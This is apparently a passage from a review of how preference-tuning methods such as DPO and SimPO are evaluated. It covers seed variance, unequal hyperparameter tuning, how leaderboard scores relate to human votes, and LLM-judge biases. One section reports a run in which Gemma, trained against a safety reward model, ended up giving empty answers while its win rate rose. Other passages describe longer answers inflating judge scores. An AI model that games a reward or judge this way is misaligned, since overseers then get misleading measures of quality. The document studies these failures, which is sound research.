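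The value of $\beta$ matters because SimPO's loss uses a per-token average, which is much smaller than the total that DPO uses. The loss compares $\beta$ times the winner's lead with the required margin $\gamma$. With Li's settings, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the winner has to lead by 5 per token in log-probability. Its tokens must then be about 150 times as probable as the loser's on average, which is practically impossible, so the loss keeps pushing hard on every pair. With the settings that Lu and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B, $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$, the tokens need to be only 1.75 times as probable.

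The low $\beta$ probably made SimPO's result worse, but it can't be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues used the higher value on a 13-billion-parameter model, and SimPO still scored only 29.6% on GSM8K, against 43.4% for DPO. On IFEval, the leaderboard's instruction-following test, SimPO did better than DPO, with 47.2% against 43.2%. So SimPO may well be a poor choice for school arithmetic, but its GSM8K score is not a guide to its IFEval score.

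### Rankings across model sizes and tests

Li also compared five methods at four model sizes. The last column uses a more lenient marking rule that doesn't require the answer in a fixed format.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting checkpoint* | *19.6%* | *31.2%* | *10.7%* | *75.8%* | |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | | 81.4% | 83.1% |
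| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

The ranking of methods almost reverses when the model grows from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with a rank correlation of −0.9 between the two sizes. SimPO moves from last to first, swapping places with SFT. Li attributes this to model size and recommends testing methods at the size people will use.

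Part of the reversal comes from how answers are marked. Switching to the lenient rule moves SimPO from first to fourth at 7 billion parameters and halves the gap between the best and worst methods from 9.4 to 4.7 percentage points. The 3-billion-parameter scores mostly reflect answer format, since the lenient rule raises the starting checkpoint from 10.7% to 62.9%. However, SFT still falls from first to last under the lenient rule.

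The reversal is also based on very few distinct runs. Li trained some of the 7-billion-parameter models with two seeds, but this was before the bug was fixed, and the two seeds gave identical scores. SimPO's lead over DPO under the strict rule is 2.0 percentage points, about as large as the standard deviation between runs of the smaller model.

The methods hardly differed on other tests. The table covers the 1.5-billion-parameter models and includes SGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for correct answers it writes during training.

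| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Average of ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% | 59.5% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 27.0% | 59.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% | 59.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% | 59.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% | 59.0% |
| **Range** | **19.3 pp** | **0.5 pp** | **0.5 pp** |

Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task in the training data. These numbers fit that conclusion, but they may only show that brief training on school arithmetic has little effect on other abilities. On the last three tests, every tuned model stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the starting checkpoint's average, so training changed scores too little for the methods to differ much. Training on a broad dataset such as UltraFeedback changes scores more. In the eleven comparisons discussed earlier, the median range on the six-test average was 3.3 percentage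 points.

Li did not run any of the leaderboard's six tests in the form the leaderboard uses. MATH comes closest, but Li used all 5,000 test problems instead of the hardest 1,324 and marked the answers with a different program. GSM8K and the three general tests belong to the leaderboard's first version, and Li did not test instruction following.

### Seed variance on IFEval

Scores on IFEval, the test that usually decides the average, seem to vary less between runs, though few measurements are available. *Less Data, Better Alignment* found standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points over four seeds. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times with their SamPO method, which compares equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens from the winning and losing answers. The models scored 60.6%, 60.7% and 60.3% on IFEval, a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and were within 0.5 points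 of one another on GSM8K. They used the strict instruction-level score and put three worked examples in the prompt, which the leaderboard doesn't do.

This is far steadier than most of Li's results, although the two studies used different models, data and methods. Authors can't assume that a noise level measured in one study applies to another, so they need to measure it in their own setup.

### Gains that held when the training was repeated

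Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, handled the seed carefully. Their method, geometric anchor preference optimisation (GAPO, no relation to the 2025 paper of that name), makes a small harmful change to the model's weights before each update and checks how much the winner's lead shrinks in each pair. Pairs whose lead shrinks a lot then get less weight. The researchers developed the method with seed 42 and afterwards trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with three new seeds. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length:

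| Method | Seed 42 (development) | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean of new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO | 35.7% | 33.9% | 34.3% | 35.3% | 34.5% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 30.4% | 30.9% | 33.0% | 31.4% |

GAPO's lowest score across seeds was above SimPO's highest. Comparing the methods seed by seed gives GAPO a lead of 3.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 4.7. This is good evidence that GAPO improves on SimPO in this setup.

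GAPO scored higher with the development seed than with any new seed, and the paper's main table reports that score. It overstates GAPO's mean by 1.2 percentage points and its lead by 0.5 points. This may be luck, but one would also expect it when researchers keep refining a method until it does well with one seed.

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, report gains that look even more reliable. Their method, CU-DPO, replaces the labels "better" and "worse" with graded scores from a language model and trains in two stages. They compared it with ordinary DPO using seven models, three mathematics datasets and three seeds. CU-DPO led by 4.5 to 5.6 percentage points in all 21 pairings of model and dataset, while the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

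The paper reports p-values below 0.0001 for all 21 comparisons, but with three pairs of runs, its test statistics correspond to p-values of 0.003 to 0.005, which are all above its corrected significance threshold of 0.0024. Each dataset has 150 test problems, so a gain of 5 percentage points is seven or eight problems. If 10% of the problems are solved by one model but not the other, the choice of problems gives the gain a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, several times the spread between seeds.

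The baseline score also doesn't match the stated test size. Mohsin and colleagues report 64.2% from a single run on 150 problems, but the closest possible scores are 64.0% and 64.7%. The actual number of test problems may have been different. The results still consistently favour CU-DPO, but the margins are less certain than the small error bars suggest. The gain doesn't come from the change of loss alone, because the method also builds its own training pairs.

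### How unequal tuning creates a gap

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate and $\beta$. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as DPO. Its authors try 20 settings, none of which makes any real difference, and report the best score, but they run DPO only once. The best of 20 noisy scores will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so the new method will appear to win:

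| Settings tried for the new method | Expected false lead if the standard deviation is 0.7 pp | If it is 2 pp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 pp | 0 pp |
| 4 | 0.7 pp | 2.1 pp |
| 12 | 1.1 pp | 3.3 pp |
| 20 | 1.3 pp | 3.7 pp |
| 48 | 1.6 pp | 4.5 pp |

Retraining with the chosen settings and new seeds removes a lead that came from luck. Choosing settings on a separate set of questions also helps, because the final test is then independent of the choice.

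Repetition can't remove a lead that comes from better settings. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five values of $\beta$, using SamPO for one epoch:

| $\beta$ | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45.6% | 33.1% |
| 0.05 | 47.4% | 30.0% |
| 0.1 | 48.2% | 29.1% |
| 0.3 | 47.1% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 47.7% | 26.7% |

One setting moved IFEval by 2.6 percentage points, more than the median lead of 1.7 that the best methods had over DPO on the six-test average. If authors gave their own method the best value here and the baseline the worst, the gap would reappear with every seed, even if the methods were equally good when properly tuned. The choice also depends on the test that guides it. The value that does best on AlpacaEval 2 does worst on IFEval, so a method tuned for chat can look weak on the leaderboard for that reason alone. (The next section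 returns to this with a grid of DPO settings on Qwen3.)

A fair study gives each method the same number of attempts. Xiao and colleagues apparently gave DPO and SimPO more attempts than their own method, SimPER, so those two had more chances of a lucky best run. But this count excludes the development of SimPER itself. Researchers usually try several versions of a new loss before they settle on one, and each version is another attempt that DPO didn't get.

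Li compares preference tuning with research on generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, which had the same problem. Hundreds of papers had claimed improvements on the original network, but in 2018 Lucic and colleagues found that most variants did no better than it in a controlled comparison.

### How many runs does a one-point claim need?

The calculation is like the one for the number of questions. For a 5% test with 80% power, the number of runs per method is approximately

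$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 + 1$$

where $\delta$ is the true gap and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs. The 1 allows for having to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs. (When the result is below about six, the exact number can be one higher.)

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method for a 1 pp gap | For a 2 pp gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 pp, as for DPO on IFEval in *Less Data, Better Alignment* | 9 | 4 |
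| 2 pp, typical of Li's DPO variants | 64 | 17 |
| 4.4 pp, as in Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 305 | 77 |

These figures are for one planned comparison, and they more than double with 60 comparisons and a Bonferroni correction. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, for 90% power, they would need about 11 runs per configuration to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points, but they didn't have the resources for either.

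Small models are cheaper to retrain. In Li's experiments, a DPO run with LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model took about six hours on one graphics card, or $18 at the quoted $3 an hour. At that rate, nine runs per method would cost about $160 and 64 runs about $1,150, not counting tuning or testing. Most research groups could afford nine runs, but 64 becomes expensive when a paper compares ten methods from four starting checkpoints.

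*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher et al., 2025) is the largest experiment of this kind. According to Li, it compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs at a single model size. That is about 200 runs per algorithm, but they covered different tasks, rewards and settings, so far fewer were exact repeats.

Authors who can't do more training runs can average the scores of several checkpoints from one run. *Signal and Noise* (2025), an Allen Institute for AI study of 30 benchmarks and 375 models, found that this consistently reduced noise. The study also made multi-task scores more reliable by leaving out the noisiest subtasks. Averaging checkpoints smooths out fluctuations late in training, but it can't show that a whole run went badly, as one of the three Greek runs did.

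More runs can't make up for too few questions either. For two methods with $n$ runs each, the two sources of error combine roughly as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{total}} \approx \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{questions}}^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

This is slightly too high, because chance changes on single questions are counted in both terms. For the six-test average, the error from the questions was about 0.4 percentage points if two models got different marks on 10% of them. In that case, with one run per method, the typical published lead of 1.7 points exceeds chance only if the average varies between seeds by less than about 0.5 points. The three comparisons behind the 1.7-point figure don't report this variation.

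## Do gains on these benchmarks go with answers that people prefer?

Across different models, higher leaderboard scores tend to go with more human votes. The link is much weaker, and can even reverse, among versions of one model tuned in different ways. Preference-tuning papers compare versions of one model, so a gain of a point or two on the six tests is poor evidence that people would prefer the new answers.

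### Scores and human votes across different models

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. If model A's rating is $\Delta$ points above model B's, A's expected share of the votes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

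When Hugging Face launched the leaderboard, it noted that scores on MMLU-Pro and BBH tend to agree with Arena votes. Pimpale and colleagues published Elo ratings and raw leaderboard scores for 51 chat models, so this can be checked. They also combined each model's six scores into one number, using the weights that best capture how the models differ. That number accounts for 74% of the variance in Elo.

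The next table shows the correlation between Elo and each test in their data. It leaves out dolly-v2-12b, whose rating is so low that it would dominate the results.

| Benchmark | Correlation with Elo, 50 models of all sizes | Correlation with Elo, the 25 models of up to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| BBH | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPQA | 0.67 | 0.26 |
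| MATH Level 5 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| MuSR | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Hugging Face's observation holds for MMLU-Pro and BBH, but IFEval scores correlate even more strongly with the votes. Among small models, the correlation is weaker on every test except MATH, and it is very weak on GPQA and MuSR, where these models score close to chance. The MATH figures are unreliable because the old marking program gave some strong models scores near zero. The other figures are imprecise because they come from only 25 small models, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.89 for IFEval and −0.15 to 0.59 for GPQA.

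Even a strong correlation leaves room for large errors in individual cases. When Pimpale and colleagues used Elo to predict the leaderboard scores of newer models, the typical error was 8.0 percentage points. By comparison, the best tuning method's median lead over DPO is less than 2 points on every test except IFEval.

Five pairs of models in the same data come closer to a tuning study, because both models in each pair share a pretrained model:

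| Lower-rated model | Higher-rated model | Elo | Expected share of votes | IFEval (pp) | Average of six (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-7b-it | gemma-1.1-7b-it | +47 | 57% | +11 | +4.2 |
| gemma-2b-it | gemma-1.1-2b-it | +31 | 54% | +4 | +0.8 |
| openchat_3.5 | openchat-3.5-0106 | +15 | 52% | +1 | +1.0 |
| openchat_3.5 | Starling-LM-7B-alpha | +12 | 52% | −4 | −0.7 |
| zephyr-7b-alpha | zephyr-7b-beta | +12 | 52% | −2 | −0.8 |

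The two largest rises in Elo came with higher leaderboard scores. With the three smallest, the average score rose once and fell twice. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a 12-point difference in Elo may be due to chance. But one would expect this pattern if the tests detect large improvements but are unreliable for small ones.

### Why the link can vanish between versions of one model

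A model's size and pretraining affect nearly everything it does. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, measured how much the six tests have in common, using more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard. They worked from the models' answers to individual questions and compared six possible explanations of why some answers go together. They preferred one in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on two abilities:

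$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a\,g + c\,s_k - b\big)$$

Here $g$ is a general ability that matters on all six benchmarks, $s_k$ is an ability specific to benchmark $k$, and $b$ is the difficulty of the question. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how much the question depends on each ability.

General ability ($g$) rises steeply with size, by about 1.05 units for a tenfold increase in parameters, and this estimate is very stable. The ability specific to IFEval hardly changes with size (−0.08 units). It depends far more on how developers tuned the model. Models that the leaderboard lists as using a chat template are 1.82 units higher on it. Hardy and colleagues conclude that gains specific to IFEval come almost entirely from tuning choices.

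The leaderboard's separate label for chat models, which covers methods such as RLHF and DPO, is associated with a lower IFEval-specific ability (−0.84 units). Many models have both labels, and the combined association is still positive. These are correlations in the leaderboard's records, and the chat template changes the prompt as well as marking a type of model, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of any training method or show that preference tuning in particular raises IFEval.

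General ability, $g$, probably explains the correlation with human votes. People tend to prefer answers from more capable models, and those models also do better on tests. A tuning study holds size and pretraining fixed, which removes most of the variation in $g$ and leaves the effect of tuning. Tuning can change answers in ways that people notice but that don't affect test scores, or change scores in ways that people don't notice.

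An invented example shows how a strong link across models can coexist with an opposite link within each model. Suppose researchers tune three models of different sizes with methods A, B and C. Each cell gives the benchmark average and then the Elo rating:

| Starting checkpoint | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24, 1065 | 25, 1050 | 26, 1035 |
| Medium | 34, 1135 | 35, 1120 | 36, 1105 |
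| Large | 44, 1205 | 45, 1190 | 46, 1175 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between benchmark average and Elo is 0.95, so someone could rely on the benchmark to choose between a small and a large model. It is a poor guide to choosing a method, because the correlation within each row is −1 and the method with the best benchmark average always produces the answers that people like least.

Real data will rarely be so extreme, but the example holds as long as tuning changes benchmark scores much less than size does. In Li's experiments, the choice of method hardly changed scores on general tests.

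### A grid of DPO settings on five sizes of Qwen3

The most detailed evidence on versions of one model comes from Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They used DPO throughout and varied two of its settings, the learning rate and $\beta$. They gave Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters the same SFT, then trained each on about 259,000 preference pairs from the public dataset Dolci-Instruct-DPO. They tried the same nine combinations of settings at every size, plus up to nine more where these looked useful.

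The researchers tested the resulting 70 models on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks judged by a language model: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, and an Elo rating based on comparisons with answers from models in the Arena. This Elo rating therefore doesn't come from human votes. The other seven, which the paper calls static, have fixed marking rules: ARC-Challenge, GPQA, GSM8K, HellaSwag, PIQA (physical common sense), TruthfulQA and IFEval.

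Mahadik and colleagues calculated how similar the rankings of the settings were for each pair of benchmarks within a group. The table gives each group's mean rank correlation and the settings that did best on the group as a whole. Learning rates are in millionths.

| Size | Settings tried | Agreement, chat | Agreement, static | Best for chat (learning rate, $\beta$) | Best for static (learning rate, $\beta$) |
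|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 4, 0.02 | 8, 0.01 |
| 4B | 18 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
| 8B | 15 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 |
| 14B | 17 | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 |

The chat benchmarks ranked the settings in broadly similar ways, while the rankings from the static ones had little in common. The best settings for the two groups also differed at every model size. The best learning rate for the static benchmarks was five times the best one for chat at 4 billion parameters, and ten times at 8 and 14 billion.

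These choices have large effects. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so we would expect the judge to prefer the better model's answer 84.5% of the time. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, but the worst settings left the model below its starting score.

Static tests can be meaningful even when they agree little with each other. Mahadik and colleagues chose tests of very different abilities, and there is no reason to expect one setting to be best for both science questions and physical common sense. If two tests ranked 15 settings independently, their rank correlation would usually be within about 0.27 of zero. At 8 billion parameters, the correlations between pairs of static tests had a standard deviation of 0.64, which is too large to be explained by chance alone. Some pairs must therefore have agreed strongly and others disagreed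 strongly, and averaging such tests can hide a trade-off between abilities.

The DPO loss on 1,300 preference pairs held back from training directly measures how well the model had learned the preferences, but it predicted the results no better. Pooled over the five sizes, its rank correlation was only 0.18 with the chat scores and 0.10 with the static ones. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat. So a model that fits new preference pairs well may still not write answers that a judge prefers.

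The contrast between chat benchmarks and static tests mostly held when the experiment changed. With UltraFeedback instead of Dolci, agreement was 0.39 to 0.62 for chat and −0.01 to 0.53 for static tests, though the two were almost equal at 8 billion parameters (0.57 and 0.53). With Llama models, the chat benchmarks agreed well at 1 and 3 billion parameters (0.65 and 0.84). At 8 billion, their average agreement fell to 0.32 because AlpacaEval 2 partly reversed the other three benchmarks' order. Without AlpacaEval 2, it was 0.92.

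That exception matters because many preference-tuning papers base their main claim on AlpacaEval 2. Mahadik and colleagues suspect the exception is caused by AlpacaEval 2's judge, which gives its verdict in a single token without explanation, but they didn't test this.

The study has several limits as a guide to the leaderboard:

- It used one seed per setting, so some differences between settings may be chance variation in training.
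- It had only 10 to 18 settings at each size, and several of the best ones lay at the edge of the range, so even better ones may lie outside it.
- It shares only GPQA and IFEval with the leaderboard. Its GPQA has just the 198 Diamond questions, and its IFEval score averages strict and loose marking.
- It varied the settings of DPO, not the method, so it shows how the tests behave when tuning changes but doesn't rank losses.

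### When chat scores rise and benchmark scores don't

The ranking of methods can also differ between the two kinds of test. SimPO clearly beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in the 2024 experiments by Meng and colleagues, but its average across the leaderboard's six tests was lower than DPO's in five of the eight later comparisons from the same starting checkpoints.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models with online DPO, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and a judge labels them. They measured how often a judge preferred each trained model's answers to the SFT model's, and how much its average score on seven older multiple-choice benchmarks differed from the SFT model's. None of the seven is on the leaderboard's second version. The table shows four of their results, each averaged over three seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

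| Training data | Model | Judge | Win rate over SFT | Change in benchmark average (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 97.9% | −5.3 ± 1.5 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | +0.5 ± 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 96.1% | +2.2 ± 0.9 |

The benchmark average rose in one case with a win rate above 95% and fell in another. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the average barely changed. Tuning may therefore change the answers in ways that these tests can't detect, even when the benchmark score stays level.

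A model can also reach a high win rate with answers that no user would prefer. In one run, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with a reward model designed to judge safety, and checked 16 of Gemma's answers at intervals. The average length fell from 206 characters at the start to 97 after 100 training steps. By step 500, all 16 answers were empty, but the win rate had climbed above 70%. An empty answer can't cause harm, so a judge that checks only for harm may well score it higher.

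In an older example, scores on two chat benchmarks diverged. In *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, He, Yuan and Gu (2024) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 in three rounds of DPO. Their method, APO, adds a step after each round that pushes the model further in the direction it has just moved.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Average answer length (characters) | MT-Bench, all eight topics | MT-Bench, five general topics |
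|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 17.1% | 1,676 | 7.64 | 9.14 |
| DPO, three rounds | 30.0% | 2,736 | 7.43 | 9.14 |
| APO, three rounds | 31.7% | 2,950 | 7.53 | 9.57 |

Both methods nearly doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, but the overall MT-Bench score fell slightly. The loss came from mathematics, coding and reasoning, the three topics outside the general group. Their average, calculated from the other two columns, fell from 5.1 to 4.6 with DPO and to 4.1 with APO. He and colleagues point out that the training data didn't teach mathematics. APO's score on the general topics rose, but neither AlpacaEval 2 nor the overall MT-Bench score shows this difference between topics.

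### Does a gain on IFEval carry over to other instructions?

Of the six benchmarks, IFEval is the most likely to reflect people's preferences, and its scores have the highest correlation with Arena votes. But anyone can write training data with the same 25 types of instruction, and a model trained on it may learn those rules without getting better at following instructions in general.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts covering 58 types of instruction that a program can check but that models are unlikely to have seen in training. They conclude that most models overfit to a small set of instruction types and have difficulty with new ones, and that IFBench remained hard even after training aimed at this skill.

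They studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model for following the instruction. This teaches particular instruction types much more directly than a general preference dataset does. Someone who tunes a model on UltraFeedback isn't necessarily training for IFEval, so a higher IFEval score may reflect a broader improvement. But if a preference dataset contains prompts with word limits and required keywords, the same problem can arise. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from an IFEval score alone.

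Other kinds of training may carry over better. *LIFT* (2026) describes two recent projects, AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, in which experts wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, with up to 40 per prompt in ComplexConstraints. It reports that rewarding models for meeting such criteria also improved their results on instruction-following tests that the training had not covered. Ordinary requests often make several demands about content as well as form, while an IFEval prompt has at most three instructions, each of which applies to the whole answer.

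Researchers can test whether a tuned model's gain on IFEval carries over to other instructions by running more benchmarks. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), which proposes a preference-learning method, reports strict scores on both IFEval and IFBench. It also reports results on FollowBench, where a language model judges whether answers follow instructions about content, situation and style that a program can't check. Gains on all three are much stronger evidence of better instruction following than a gain on IFEval alone.

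Even then, the case would cover only part of what people want. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many instructions from real users have no answer that a program can verify, and that their own instructions may "sometimes seem unnatural or contrived". Better answers also don't guarantee a higher IFEval score. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares ways of selecting a smaller, better set of examples for instruction tuning. The selected data improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on the full dataset did better on IFEval.

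### Are the judges right?

So far this comparison has treated chat benchmarks as the better guide to preferences, but a language model judges the answers. If the judge rewards long answers and attractive formatting, a method can score higher by producing more of both, and the leaderboard tests might be correct in showing no improvement. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2024 paper by Feuer and colleagues, describes the failures of such judges.

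In the experiment by He and colleagues, APO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 24.7 percentage points, or by 14.6 points after adjusting for length. By this estimate, about 10 points of the apparent improvement came from answers that had grown 76% longer. The growth began in training, where a small ranking model tended to label the longer answer in each pair as the winner.

Mahadik and colleagues list two more known biases in judges, which can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt or because they wrote it themselves. To check whether their results depended on the judge, they repeated the chat evaluations with a judge from the Gemma family instead of Qwen. For models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the two judges' overall rankings of the nine shared settings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because such a small model's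 answers differ too little for a judge to tell them apart.

The high agreement between the two judges makes it unlikely that the rankings result from biases specific to one of them. It can't rule out a bias that both share, such as favoring long answers. Agreement between the chat benchmarks can't rule out such a bias either, since all four in the main analysis used the same judge.

Comparisons with people help only partly. He et al. cite a rank correlation of 0.93 between AlpacaEval 2 and human annotators, but agreement on only 68.1% of judgements, when chance would give about 50% on a choice between two answers. Both figures can be true because, much as in the invented example, a judge can be unreliable on single answers and still rank models correctly when the gaps between them are large. The gaps between versions of one model are usually smaller.

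He et al. note that humans, like GPT-4, tend to favour longer answers, so a judge with the same tendency may be reflecting voters' preferences accurately. No benchmark can settle whether longer answers are really better, because that depends on what developers should aim for.

A disagreement between chat scores and leaderboard scores therefore doesn't show which is right. The judge was wrong about the empty answers, but in other cases the leaderboard may not have tested what improved. Reading a sample of the answers would reveal errors like the judge's. A blind comparison by people, with answers of similar length, would be the most direct check on whether the answers had improved in ways the leaderboard didn't test. Mahadik and colleagues also recommend targeted human assessment before important decisions when two judges rank the settings differently.

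### What the six tests leave out

The instructions researchers give to judges list what a preferred answer should have. Oh and colleagues published two sets of instructions, one for UltraFeedback and one for data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table compares the main criteria in these sets with the leaderboard's tests.

| What the judge should look for | Closest leaderboard test | What the test misses |
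|---|---|---|
| Following the user's instructions | IFEval | Instructions about content or purpose |
| Accuracy | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH | False statements in a written explanation |
| Honesty about limits and uncertainty | None | Whether the model admits that it doesn't know |
| Avoiding harm | None | Whether the model refuses a dangerous request |
| Completeness and clarity | None | Whether the answer covers the question and is easy to follow |
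| Suitable tone | None | Whether the answer fits the situation |

The multiple-choice tests can't measure honesty because the harness always selects an option, even when the model would otherwise answer "I don't know". The first version of the leaderboard included TruthfulQA, but the second has no similar test.

None of the six tests measures whether a model declines requests for help with a crime either, so teaching or removing this caution doesn't in itself change the model's score. NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, named partly after a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse, still had a higher leaderboard average with the chat template than Llama-3-Instruct-8B-DPO. Refusals of harmless requests would show up only if the model turned down an IFEval prompt or a mathematics problem.

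People can prefer one answer to another for its tone alone. Suppose someone asks for help writing a note of fewer than 100 words to a friend whose father has died. One model writes a warm, simple note and another writes a stiff, impersonal paragraph. If both keep to the limit, they get the same IFEval score, and the other five tests have no question like this.

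## Can the six scores show that preference tuning has damaged a model?

A large drop on any of the six tests may mean that tuning has harmed the model. MMLU-Pro also has enough questions to show when a small model has lost almost nothing that the test measures. Researchers can use the scores this way without assuming that the tests measure preferences. A method passes if the tuned model does about as well as its starting checkpoint, even if no score improves.

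### How tuning could cost knowledge

When a model learns to give preferred answers and gets worse at other things, researchers call the loss the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training models with human feedback. It treats the loss as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities while learning a new task.

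A model's knowledge and its style depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes polite answers more likely can also change the answer to a chemistry question. DPO's loss does little to prevent this, because it compares the model with the reference model only on the answers in the training pairs and doesn't directly penalise changes to other text. Tuning can also make both answers in a pair less likely, which Liu and colleagues call likelihood collapse. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be worse than either answer.

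Some preference pairs damage a model more than others. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on different fifths of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices between answers. They sorted the pairs by how strongly the model already favoured one answer, with extra weight where it favoured the preferred answer. Training on the fifth where the model's preferences were weakest lowered its average score on five tests of general ability by 0.1 percentage points, and training on the fifth where they were strongest lowered it by 3.5. The model also learned the least about preferences from that last fifth. Kim and colleagues argue that a model learns little from a pair it already ranks correctly, and has to change a lot to reverse a strong preference for the rejected answer. When they sorted the pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, scores fell by 0.4 and 2.2 points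 at the extremes. DPO adds up log probabilities over all tokens, so a large difference in length can produce large updates.

### What tuned models have lost

When Hugging Face launched the leaderboard, it pointed out that Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA, against 19.67 for the pretrained version, and wondered whether Meta's extensive instruction tuning had affected the model's expert knowledge. The raw score fell from about 40% to 29%, a drop too large to attribute to the choice of questions. But Meta used both SFT and preference tuning, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and the model is far larger than those in a typical tuning study. Hugging Face also saw lower MATH scores in some chat versions, but this is weaker evidence because the old marking program may have caused part of the drop.

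Two papers measured how small models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K changed. Kim and colleagues trained on all the helpfulness or harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compares two settings of a method that lets users adjust the strength of alignment. All changes are in percentage points.

| Source | Model | Training or setting | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
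| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | helpfulness | −2.6 | −8.6 | −9.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | harmlessness | −3.1 | −8.3 | −6.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | helpfulness | −0.5 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | harmlessness | −0.5 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| *Flexible Realignment* | Llama-3.1-8B | stronger alignment | +0.2 | −2.3 | – |
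| *Flexible Realignment* | Qwen2.5-7B | stronger alignment | −2.1 | −16.7 | – |

Llama lost more in the first study and Qwen in the second, so neither family is consistently more fragile. A model can also learn preferences without losing as much. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama on only 5% of the helpfulness pairs, chosen to avoid the risky kinds, its MMLU score fell by 0.3 points and its GSM8K score rose by 0.7. The model then ranked new preference pairs correctly 66.3% of the time, compared with 65.4% after training on all the helpfulness pairs.

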